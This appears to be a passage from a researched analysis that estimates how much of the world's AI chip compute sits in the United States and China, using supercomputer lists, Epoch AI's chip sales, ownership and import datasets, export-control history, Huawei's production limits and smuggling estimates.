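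Some announcements give the number of server racks instead. A rack can hold a single eight-chip server or, in Nvidia's NVL72 design, 72 chips, so a rack count is almost useless without the rack model.

Missing chip types may also lead the dataset to understate China's use of Chinese-designed chips. These make up less than 2 percent of the performance in the dataset, but Pilz and colleagues lack hardware details for a disproportionate number of Chinese systems and think many of the unidentified chips are Chinese. The dataset therefore can't show how far China depends on Nvidia, which is one of the main questions for people who study export controls.

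The most consequential habit may be reporting one total for a whole computing zone with several data centres. The 2025 study excluded entries that were not clearly on a single site. Without such exclusions, China's total looks very different. De Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026), in *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, a note by Federal Reserve staff, added up all the systems in Epoch AI's database. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data* has the results for the end of 2024:

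| | 16-bit FLOP/s | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.2 × 10²⁰ | 62% |
| China | 3.5 × 10²⁰ | 23% |
| European Union | 5.1 × 10¹⁹ | 3% |
| Rest of the world | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 11% |

Pilz and colleagues had 1.46 × 10²⁰ for China at the same date, less than half as much. Some of the difference may come from possible duplicates, or from systems that Epoch AI added after the paper. But the three large multi-site Chinese entries described earlier total 1.1 × 10²⁰, which would explain about half of the difference. So China's share can be 15 or 23 percent, depending largely on how one treats entries that nobody outside Epoch AI can look up.

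### Has secrecy reduced the coverage?

Pilz and colleagues think that Chinese owners have probably become more secretive, but that this "has not impacted our data coverage". Their evidence is that the number of Chinese systems they added fell in 2021 and 2022 but rose again in 2024, and that their dataset consistently contained 10 to 20 percent of IDC's total for China.

The second point is weaker than it looks because coverage fell from 14 percent in 2020 to 10 percent in 2023, while owners were disclosing less, and doubled only afterward. Also, if a company hides 100,000 chips from both IDC and Epoch AI, the coverage figure doesn't change.

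The claim is also hard to reconcile with the dataset's almost complete lack of H20s, H800s and Tencent chips, and its 3 percent coverage of ByteDance. These gaps arise partly because the comparisons leave out systems with a known performance but an unknown chip type, which are common in China. The researchers also found two Tencent systems but couldn't determine the hardware or performance of either. Their claim is therefore defensible for China's total, at least up to 2024, but it doesn't hold for which companies have the chips or which chips they have.

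The Federal Reserve data suggests that the Chinese total became less reliable in 2025. The published table has no Chinese figures for January to June, and the other columns have shifted left in those rows, so China's capacity appears to fall by five sixths. When the Chinese series resumes in July, it is only 3 percent higher than in December 2024, while the American total has grown by 52 percent.

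Trade figures in the same data make such a standstill hard to believe. China and Hong Kong imported about $80 billion of servers, graphics cards and related parts from January to July 2025, 70 percent more than a year earlier. The United States imported about $130 billion, yet its recorded capacity grew almost 50 times as much as China's. The count probably missed much of what China added, even with generous allowances for the ordinary computers included in the trade categories, Hong Kong's re-exports and the time it takes to install new chips.

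De Soyres and colleagues describe the Chinese figures as lower bounds that reflect only verified systems, and they leave China out of their chart of planned capacity because they have too little information. A lower bound on China's total doesn't give a lower bound on its share, because the American figures come from the same incomplete dataset and are also too low. China's true share could be higher or lower than the published one.

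### How American secrecy differs

American companies also reveal little. The dataset covers Amazon, Apple and Google about as poorly as it covers ByteDance and Tencent. Most large American cloud companies stay off the Top500, and Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Reuters that LineShine would not make the top five if those companies took part.

Some American announcements are just as vague as Chinese ones. In 2023 Amazon advertised clusters of 20,000 H100s without saying whether each was on one campus, so Pilz and colleagues left them out. The motives are mostly commercial. A company may want to impress investors with its largest machine but has no reason to tell competitors how many others it has.

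American chips are easier to count because outsiders can trace spending on them. Pilz and colleagues estimated Microsoft's stock this way. A single customer, which analysts at the bank UBS believed to be Microsoft, accounted for 19 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2023. Nvidia had shipped between 2.5 and 4.5 million H100s by the end of 2024. If Microsoft consistently bought 19 percent of them, it had between 475,000 and 855,000. The range is wide, but the estimate doesn't depend on Microsoft announcing any data centres, and the researchers had found only 118,000 of those chips by looking for clusters.

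The same reasoning works for chips that Chinese companies buy legally. They reportedly spent $5 billion on A800s and H800s in 2023, which would be about 200,000 chips at an assumed price of $25,000 each. This reasoning doesn't work for smuggled chips, because the seller's accounts show a buyer in some other country. It also doesn't work for chips from Huawei and other Chinese designers, because those sales don't appear in an American seller's accounts.

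## Estimating shares from chip sales and customs records

Epoch AI has extended this way of counting from single customers to the whole market. It estimates how many AI chips each vendor has sold, then works out who bought them and where they went. It published the results in 2026 as three datasets: Chip Sales in January, Chip Owners in April and Chip Imports in October. These datasets don't depend on owners announcing their data centres, so they can include Amazon's chips and the H20s sold to China, both of which were missing from the 2025 list of supercomputers.

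### Chip Sales: from revenue to chips

Chip Sales covers the main AI chips of Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates to 8 January 2026, puts their combined capacity at more than 15 million H100e. The 2025 list had about 1 million H100e in the United States, China and the EU. If the world's stock doubled between the two counts, the list covered roughly 13 percent of the stock at the time, in line with its compilers' estimate of 10 to 20 percent.

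For Nvidia, You and colleagues start from the revenue the company reports every quarter. The calculation for the H20 in the year to January 2025, using the middle of each range, goes like this:

1. Nvidia reported $102.3 billion of data-centre revenue from computing products, as distinct from networking.
2. Between 1 and 5 percent of that was software and cloud services, which leaves about $99 billion of hardware.
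3. The H20 made up about 13 percent of sales, judging by Nvidia's comments to investors, or $12.9 billion.
4. At an average price of $12,200, that is about 1.06 million chips.
5. Each H20 is worth 0.15 H100e, so the total is about 160,000 H100e.

Analysts quoted by Reuters put H20 shipments in 2024 at about 1 million, close to the estimate above. In the actual model, You and colleagues give each uncertain input a range instead of a single value. They draw random values from these ranges many times (a Monte Carlo simulation) and report the median along with an interval that should contain the true value 90 percent of the time.

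Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, not counting China. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its Blackwell figure is 15 percent below his, which is not bad for an estimate based on press reports of prices. But this check isn't fully independent, because the team had used Huang's figures to adjust the model. After they fixed a bug that had made prices too high, the model produced more H100s and H200s than Nvidia had disclosed, so they raised their price assumptions slightly.

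The estimates for the other four vendors use less direct evidence:

- **Google** buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, which reported $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2024 financial year. You and colleagues remove networking products and about $1 billion from Meta, which leaves $7 to 7.5 billion from Google. They get the price of a TPU by adding up what its parts cost and allowing Broadcom a profit margin of about 60 percent.
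- **Amazon's** total comes from two data-centre campuses built for Anthropic, which hold about 1.3 million of its Trainium2 chips. The team assumes that this is about half of all Trainium2 chips.
- **AMD** said that its AI chips brought in over $5 billion in 2024, but it doesn't usually separate them from its other data-centre chips.
- **Huawei's** figures come from outside analysts, who disagree.

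Seemingly minor assumptions can change the total a lot. In late January 2026, You and colleagues revised their assumption about how fast Google switches production to each new TPU. Their estimate of the number of TPUs rose by 5 percent, but their estimate of the TPUs' computing power rose by 36 percent because more of the chips were recent models. With the later estimate of almost 4 million H100e of TPUs, a revision of that size changes the total by about 1 million H100e, as much as Epoch AI attributes to all companies in China combined.

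The disagreement about Huawei matters more for China's share. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected 653,000 of Huawei's newer 910C chips and 152,000 of the older 910B. The brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000 of each, and the US Commerce Department gave a total of 200,000, possibly counting only chips made entirely within China. You et al. mostly follow SemiAnalysis, because its work is more detailed, and estimate 530,000 H100e, with an interval of 450,000 to 620,000. Bernstein's numbers would come to about 390,000 on the same conversion, which is below that interval, so the interval is too narrow to reflect how much the analysts differ.

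Chip Sales also leaves out every Chinese chip designer except Huawei, which makes China's share too low. It excludes gaming chips, which some people use for AI. Its Nvidia figures start in 2022 and include chips that have since failed or gone out of use. Leaving out the older chips makes little difference because the market has grown so fast.

### Chip Owners: from chips to companies

To assign the chips to owners, Epoch AI gives all TPUs to Google, all Trainium chips to Amazon and all Huawei chips to China. Nvidia's chips are harder, since it has many customers and rarely names them. Nvidia has said repeatedly that its largest four or five customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half using estimates from Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia, then adjusts the result to fit later evidence:

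| | Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | 5% | 7–8% |

The shares in the 2025 column are based partly on judgement. For example, Epoch AI raised Meta's share from 11 percent to about 13 percent. At 11 percent, Nvidia's chips would have taken up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than the year before, which seemed unlikely when Meta was spending heavily on AI.

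The main evidence for Chinese customers is Nvidia's revenue from chips it designed for China, such as the A800, H800 and H20. Export controls have made this part of the count easier because they led Nvidia to sell separate models in China.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's AI compute. The five American hyperscalers together held 71 percent, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Chinese companies together held just over 5 percent, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers, and their share had been falling.

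These shares measure who owns the compute, not where it is, so they can't directly confirm that 75 percent of AI compute is in the United States, but they do limit what the American-owned share could be. Elon Musk's xAI held another 3 percent or so, which brings the known American total to 74 percent. The remaining 21 percent or so belonged to everyone else outside China, including American cloud companies such as CoreWeave. American companies therefore owned between 74 and 95 percent of the world's AI compute.

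China's 5 percent share excludes smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up about 3 percent of the world's stock, and including them would raise China's share to a little over 8 percent. Huawei's chips are the largest part of the 5 percent, so analysts' disagreement about Huawei makes that share uncertain too. It would fall by about 0.7 percentage points using Bernstein's figures for 2025, and by almost 2 using the Commerce Department's.

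The shares are more reliable than the chip counts. If the assumed price of an H100 is 10 percent too high, the totals for Microsoft, Meta and Oracle are all too low by a similar proportion, and their shares barely change. Such errors cancel out less for China's share, because China's total depends on separate evidence about H20 revenue and Huawei's production.

### Chip Imports: from companies to countries

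To find out where chips end up, Melito and Juniewicz at Epoch AI turned to customs records, which they combined with data on domestic production. They estimate that 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The logic of any such estimate is simple:

compute added in a country = imports − re-exports + chips the country makes and keeps

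Applying it is difficult, because customs officials record categories of goods and their value in dollars, not AI chips and their speed.

Countries classify goods with shared six-digit codes. Nvidia puts its servers under 8471.50 and its graphics cards and AI accelerators under 8473.30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*, which cautions that codes alone can't separate AI servers from cheap laptops. Some countries use longer, more specific codes, but these can mislead too. The United States has a ten-digit code for GPUs, and the Federal Reserve (2026) notes that imports under it are far smaller than Nvidia's production would imply. This is probably because most GPUs arrive mounted on cards or in servers, which have other codes. American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025) describes the same problem for chips of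 all kinds, with the United States reporting 3 percent of the world's chip imports but using about a quarter of the world's chips.

Even if an analyst could isolate the AI chips, a dollar of imports buys very different amounts of compute depending on the model. At the prices You and colleagues use, $1 billion would buy:

| | Price per chip | H100e per chip | H100e for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
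| Nvidia H20 | $12,200 | 0.15 | 12,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | $25,000 | 1 | 40,000 |
| Google TPU v7 | $12,000 | 2.3 | 190,000 |

The TPU gives about 16 times as much compute per dollar as the H20. China bought H20s and Google buys TPUs, so comparing the two countries' imports in dollars understates the American lead. In the first seven months of 2025, for example, the United States imported only about 1.6 times as much computer equipment by value as China and Hong Kong did, though ordinary computers account for some of that.

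### Chips that stop on the way

A chip can cross several borders before it is used. Most AI chips come from Taiwan, and many go to another country to be built into servers. Mexico supplies about a quarter of American imports of AI-related goods, according to Business Today's *AI boom widens US trade deficit by $200 billion*, although that category also includes cooling and electrical equipment. Suppose a Taiwanese company sends 10,000 chips to a Mexican factory, which builds them into servers for Texas. An analyst using only Taiwan's export records would place the chips in Mexico, and one adding up every country's imports would count them twice. To correct for this, the analyst has to subtract Mexico's server exports, which have a different customs code and a higher value than the chips inside them.

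Licensed sales to China could now skew estimates in the other direction. Under terms set in January 2026, every H200 sold to China must first enter the United States for inspection, as Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* explains. A count of American imports that ignored re-exports would include all of these chips. Most of them must then stay outside mainland China, largely in Hong Kong, which is a separate customs territory. ByteDance and Tencent each had permission from Washington to buy up to 100,000 H200s but had received only about 10,000 on the mainland. Counts of H200s in China could therefore eventually differ by a factor of ten, depending on whether they include Hong Kong.

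It is hard to know whether chips shipped to Southeast Asia stay there. Taiwan's exports of computers to Malaysia surged in early 2025. The chips could have been for Malaysian data centres or for onward shipment, and some buyers may have been stocking up before new American rules planned for May. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, and its owners may have ties to China, according to C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade. Chips imported by such a company belong in China's hosted share only if the company sends them on to China.

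Customs records are often too incomplete to show how many restricted chips reach China. Ferreira (2026), in *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, reports that C4ADS traced shipments to China through Vietnam, India, Malaysia and Hong Kong, and that some of the records listed no value or weight. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it looked at only six months of government records and counted only the chips that documents mentioned explicitly.

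Customs data has an advantage over sales data in counting smuggled chips. A smuggler has to deceive the exporting country but may have less reason to deceive China, where importing the chip may be legal. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. An estimate based on Chinese import records can therefore include some smuggled chips without identifying them as smuggled, which may be one reason China's share is about 10 percent in Chip Imports but only 5 percent in Chip Owners.

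### Do these counts support the 75 percent figure?

The 72 percent figure covers chips supplied up to June 2026, while the 75 percent figure describes March 2025. The American share changed a lot in between, so the first figure doesn't confirm the second, even though they are close.

Epoch AI's estimate that sales grow about 2.5-fold a year makes it possible to combine Banyan Hill's figures for each period into a running total. The table assumes the same growth rate throughout:

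| | Part of all compute supplied since 2022 | US share of new compute | US share of the running total at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2024 | 24% | 60–63% | 62% |
| 2025 | 39% | 72% | 68% |
| January–June 2026 | 37% | 78% | 72% |

The running total ends at 72 percent, the same as Epoch AI's own figure. This is reassuring because the yearly numbers come second-hand from an investor newsletter.

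By this method, the American share in March 2025 was about 64 percent, 11 points lower than in the list of supercomputers. The difference in precision can't explain the gap, because measuring the list in H100e would raise its American share further. The time it takes to install chips can't explain it either, unless American buyers installed them much faster than everyone else.

The list's focus on large, well-publicised machines probably explains more. The list gives all countries other than the United States and China only about 10 percent of the world's compute, while Chip Imports gives them about 18 percent. A search of news articles can easily miss smaller sites in these countries, but the sites still import their chips through customs. But some of the 18 percent may be chips that have since moved on to China, or servers that an analyst wrongly counted in the country where they were assembled.

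Ownership data gives some support to the lower figure. American companies owned at least 74 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, when the running total puts 68 percent in the United States. The owned share should be larger, since American cloud companies build many data centres abroad. If the United States already hosted 75 percent in March 2025 and its share has risen since, American companies would have to own considerably more than the 74 percent that Epoch AI can identify. This is possible, because much of the "other" category is probably American too.

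The chip counts support the claim that most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, but they suggest that 75 percent is too high for the date it describes. They provide less evidence about whether 15 percent was right for China. The 10 percent in Chip Imports is an average over four and a half years, and Chinese companies' share of ownership was falling during that time, so China's hosted share may well have been above 10 percent in early 2025.

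### Is the American share rising?

The rise in the US share of new compute is probably real. It went from about 62 percent to 78 percent in 18 months, and the hyperscalers' share of ownership rose over roughly the same period. The timing also makes sense, because sales of the H20 to China stopped in April 2025, just as Nvidia was moving to the much faster Blackwell chips, which it couldn't legally sell there. By Banyan Hill's figures, China's average chip since 2022 was only about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere.

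The inspection rule for H200s could have inflated the American share for 2026, but not by much. Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s for China, according to the Institute for Progress. If all of them had entered the United States by June and an analyst had wrongly counted them as staying, they would account for about 2 percent of the roughly 12 million H100e supplied worldwide in the first half of 2026. The American share would then be 76 percent instead of 78, still higher than in 2025. Unrecorded smuggling is a more serious source of doubt, because it could have grown as legal sales stopped. But it would cancel the whole rise since 2024 only if about 2 million H100e counted as being in the United States had gone elsewhere in those six months.

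The Institute for Progress still put the US share of the world's AI compute at roughly 75 percent in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate for June was about three points lower. If the United States keeps receiving 78 percent of new compute, however, its share of the total will reach 75 percent when the world's stock next doubles, which at the current rate will be around March 2027.

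## Estimating the AI chips inside China

The AI chips inside China got there in three ways. Chinese companies bought some legally from abroad, Chinese designers such as Huawei supplied others, and smugglers brought in the rest. In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated each group separately, with ranges meant to contain the true value 90 percent of the time:

| | Median (H100e) | Range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
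| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.35 million |
| Total | 1.8 million | |

The total is about 9 percent of the 20 million H100e that ChinaTalk uses as the world total. It excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad but includes chips that have burned out. The evidence is much stronger for some of the three groups than for others. The top of the range is 1.4 times the bottom for legal imports and seven times the bottom for smuggled chips.

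### Legal imports under changing export controls

Legal imports are the easiest to count because the sellers are public companies and Nvidia sold China separate models, designed to fit the American rules of the time. The table groups ChinaTalk's figures by the rules in force:

| Period | American rules | Main chips sold to China | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 2022 | No general limit on AI chips | A100 | 201,000 | 63,000 |
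| October 2022 to October 2023 | Limits on arithmetic speed combined with connection speed | A800, H800 | 238,000 | 155,000 |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | Much stricter limits on arithmetic speed | H20 | 1,528,000 | 245,000 |

The first export controls did little to slow purchases. Nvidia got around them by slowing the connections between chips while leaving each chip's computing speed almost unchanged. In the year before the United States closed this loophole, Chinese companies bought more than twice as much compute as in the two years before the controls. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim, a compute researcher at the think tank RAND, blames the loophole on errors in the 2022 specifications and says the resulting chips enabled the rise of DeepSeek.

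The H20 makes up three quarters of the chips in the legal total but less than half of the computing power. The A100 figure is the least certain, because Nvidia sold the same model worldwide and analysts have to guess how many went to China. The total also includes a small number of AMD MI308X chips, for which ChinaTalk's conversion looks too high. It counts each as two thirds of an H100, over four times as much as an H20, although AMD designed the chip to fit the same limits. Correcting this would remove only about 17,000 H100e from the total.

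In April 2025 the United States began requiring a licence for the H20. It relented in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

### The H200 and the stockpile in Hong Kong

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications. The new policy covers chips with a "total processing performance" below 21,000, according to the legal news site JD Supra. This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 scores about 15,800, while Nvidia's newer B300 scores about 54,000 and remains banned.

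According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, the licences cap exports to China at half the quantity shipped to American customers and subject the chips to a 25 percent tariff when they enter the United States for the required testing. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers.

Beijing then held up imports. It let several large internet companies bring in about 10,000 H200s each, but about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong in November, according to Reuters reporting in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that on 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said, without giving a reason, that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China.

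An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong amount to 600,000 H100e. That is more than all the legal imports in ChinaTalk's total, which includes no H200s. Beijing could more than double China's legally imported compute with a single decision.

The size of the stockpile is uncertain, though, because the reported figure comes from two anonymous sources and is hard to match with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $25,000 each, roughly the price of an H100, that would be 96,000 chips, while the reported 600,000 would cost $15 billion. Either Nvidia sold most of the stockpile in earlier quarters, or it hasn't yet recorded the sales, or the reported number is too high.

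Chinese companies have meanwhile turned to weaker chips that need no licence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards, mostly for inference. Nvidia may fill only 5 to 10 percent of the orders, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. That would still be 150,000 to 300,000 cards, and a count limited to data-centre chips would miss them all.

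### Chinese designs, often with foreign parts

Huawei supplies more than three quarters of the compute in ChinaTalk's total for Chinese-designed chips:

| Designer | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1,250,000 | 701,000 |
| Alibaba (T-Head) | 470,000 | 71,000 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 27,000 |
| Baidu (Kunlunxin) | 200,000 | 26,000 |
| Five smaller companies | 195,000 | 37,000 |

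Huawei's competitors have together sold almost as many chips as Huawei, but most of theirs are much slower. ChinaTalk considers this total more reliable than the one for smuggling because some of the numbers come from company reports. Huawei's numbers, however, come mostly from analysts, whose estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four.

China can't necessarily make Chinese-designed chips on its own. An AI chip combines one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply them with data. China has trouble making enough logic dies and enough HBM.

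Huawei's main supplier of logic dies is SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. Export controls deny SMIC the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, about half as many as the process that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses for Nvidia's latest chips. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that fewer than half of SMIC's dies worked, compared with 90 percent at TSMC on a similar process. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, which is probably why Huawei cut die size from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400 in its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950.

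Huawei avoided much of this problem by getting dies from TSMC through the Chinese company Sophgo, in breach of the controls. Heim estimates that it got about 3 million dies, equivalent to about 1 million H100e. A 910B has one die and counts as about a third of an H100, so 3 million dies used in 910Bs would make about 1 million H100e. Used in 910Cs, which have two dies each, they would make about 1.15 million.

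Adding Heim's million to ChinaTalk's total would count many of the same chips twice. The 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs in that total need 1.9 million logic dies, so TSMC could have made all of them, leaving over a million dies for failures and later use. SMIC certainly made some, but the total of 904,000 H100e is a poor measure of how many AI chips China can manufacture by itself.

### The memory shortage

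Memory is now the tighter limit. The United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, but the plan had leaked in July, and Chinese companies used the time to stock up. Epoch AI estimates that they bought 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each, and that 80 percent went to Huawei. From there it is possible to work out what remained at the start of 2026:

1. Huawei's share was 10.4 million stacks.
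2. About 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, used 1.5 million, assuming that a fifth of chips fail during assembly.
3. About 610,000 910Cs, with eight stacks each, used 6.1 million.
4. The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs.

Epoch AI raises the last figure to 430,000, because it thinks smuggled memory replaced some of the stockpile in 2025. It expects Huawei to use up the rest in 2026. Its estimate for the whole year is 1.5 million chips:

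| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM from the stockpile | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's total output for the year at 880,000 H100e. That is a little under 4 percent of the 23 million H100e it expects from Nvidia's 5.9 million chips, or 6 percent at the most optimistic end of its ranges. The weakest part of the estimate is the amount of smuggled memory, which Epoch AI inferred from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung chips and calls highly speculative. But the smuggled memory affects too few chips to change the overall conclusion.

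The chips with Chinese HBM come to only about half a percent of Nvidia's output. Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei's production could fall unless Chinese memory makers expand quickly.

### Huawei's plans and the case for faster growth

Huawei says it will double the performance of its chips with each of the next two generations, reaching the Ascend 970 in late 2028. That chip would come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. SMIC's next process is only about 20 percent denser, so most of the fourfold gain would have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. The starting point, the Ascend 950, has only about half the 8-bit speed of an H100. That ratio is lower than the 910C's H100e figure, although the 950 adds 8-bit and 4-bit formats that the 910C lacks.

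Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its current CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, and it plans to ship one with 8,192 by the end of 2026. Nvidia's standard rack links 72. Huawei's new system is less impressive than its chip count suggests, because distant chips will have to share connections, while every chip in Nvidia's rack can exchange data with every other at full speed. Huawei hasn't published the measurements that would show how much this matters. In the longer term, it plans to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding, but the first AI chip to use it is due in 2030.

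SMIC's factory capacity supports the case for faster growth. SemiAnalysis estimated that the company could process 45,000 advanced silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027, and calculated that it could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else. By these estimates, Huawei could greatly increase production once it has enough memory.

China's HBM production is growing, though slowly. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, to raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. From this, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make about 1 million H100e in 2028 with Chinese HBM alone, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output. This estimate is better treated as a minimum than a forecast because it excludes chips without HBM, which make up half of Huawei's output in 2026. Huawei could build more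 of those chips if it accepted their lower bandwidth, though its published plans don't include this.

In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. This would be 14 to 20 times its 2026 output and would transform what Chinese companies can do, but it would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Sceptics of export controls can correctly cite Huawei's growth, and supporters can correctly cite its remaining gap with Nvidia.

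### Smuggled chips

ChinaTalk based its smuggling figure on an estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. It counted each chip as one H100e and added a simulated 312,000 H100e for 2025. The 2025 figure had been 240,000, but ChinaTalk raised it by 30 percent after American prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips.

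Epoch AI published a higher estimate the same month, with a median of 660,000 H100e and a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The two estimates of the number of chips are closer, at about 378,000 and 466,000, but Epoch AI assumes more of them were B200s, each of which counts as about 2.5 H100e.

Epoch AI reached its number from two directions. The first starts with chips that went missing outside China. Indictments, plea deals and press investigations describe about 157,000 such chips, worth 282,000 H100e, and two cases account for almost 90 percent of the compute:

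- **Supermicro:** about 141,000 H100e. Prosecutors allege that employees sold servers to a front company that passed most of them on to China, but the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of them there.
- **Megaspeed:** about 111,000 H100e. The Singapore company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia found about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 may be in China or somewhere else.

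To estimate total smuggling from the known cases, Epoch AI has to guess what share of smuggling is detected. Its median guess is 25 percent, based partly on research on tax evasion, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. At 25 percent, the known cases would imply a total of 1.1 million H100e if every chip in them had reached China. Epoch AI discounts the allegations heavily, so its median estimate is 530,000.

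The second method starts with the sellers inside China, where trading in these chips is legal and fairly open. The *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by roughly 200 to 12,000 chips per seller per year, then adds chips that buyers smuggled in without a middleman. This gives a median of 700,000 H100e. Because the range for sales per seller is so wide, the agreement between the two methods is weak support for either.

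Averaging the two methods' estimates also makes the final range narrower than the range from either method. This is justified only if the methods' errors are independent, and they may not be. The *Financial Times* reported sales of $1 billion of chips in three months of 2025, many of them in Supermicro servers, so the same shipments may appear in both estimates. Epoch AI calls it almost certain that smugglers brought in more than 300,000 H100e. That seems too confident, because much of the evidence comes from two unproven cases and the first method's range starts at 180,000.

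Juniewicz's comparison of customs records, described earlier, doesn't depend on smugglers being caught. He found that China recorded $3.2 billion more in servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 than Malaysia recorded leaving for China. If the whole gap was smuggled AI servers, they would amount to about 140,000 to 180,000 H100e at the prices in the *Financial Times* and Supermicro cases. The real amount could be lower, since goods shipped through a third place such as Hong Kong can produce the same gap without smuggling. The estimate also can't be added to the other cases, because it may include servers from Megaspeed, whose data centres are in Malaysia. But if nearly all of the gap was smuggling, ChinaTalk's lower bound of 193,500 for all routes would mean that few chips came through other countries.

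The two groups' totals for chips inside China are much closer than their smuggling estimates. Epoch AI's figures imply about 1.2 million H100e of legal and Chinese-designed chips, or 1.9 million including smuggled chips, while ChinaTalk's total is 1.8 million. ChinaTalk took most of its sales figures from Epoch AI, so the similar totals are weaker evidence of accuracy than two independent estimates would be.

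### How well Chinese chips perform

All these totals use rated speed, which flatters Chinese chips for training and undersells the newer ones for inference. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, modelled how many of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs it takes to match one GB300, Nvidia's B300 in its server form:

| Measure | Ascend 950DTs per GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | about 2 |
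| Rated arithmetic speed | about 5 |
| Inference | 2.9–3.3 |
| Training | 8–10 |

The gap is widest in training because thousands of chips have to keep exchanging results, and one slow or broken machine holds up the rest. Huawei reported that about 6,000 of its chips reached 30 percent of their rated speed in a carefully tuned run, not counting time lost to breakdowns. If the model is right, a count based on rated speed overstates the 950DT by a factor of 1.6 to 2 for training.

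The older 910C, which supplies most of Huawei's compute so far, falls further short of its rated speed. That speed is almost a third of the GB300's, but Cunningham estimates that it also takes 8 to 10 910Cs to match one GB300 in training. Rated speed therefore overstates the 910C's relative training performance by a factor of about 2.5 to 3. DeepSeek's finding that a 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100 implies a much smaller correction. A model of a whole training run includes delays and failures that a comparison of single chips can miss, but it also depends on more assumptions.

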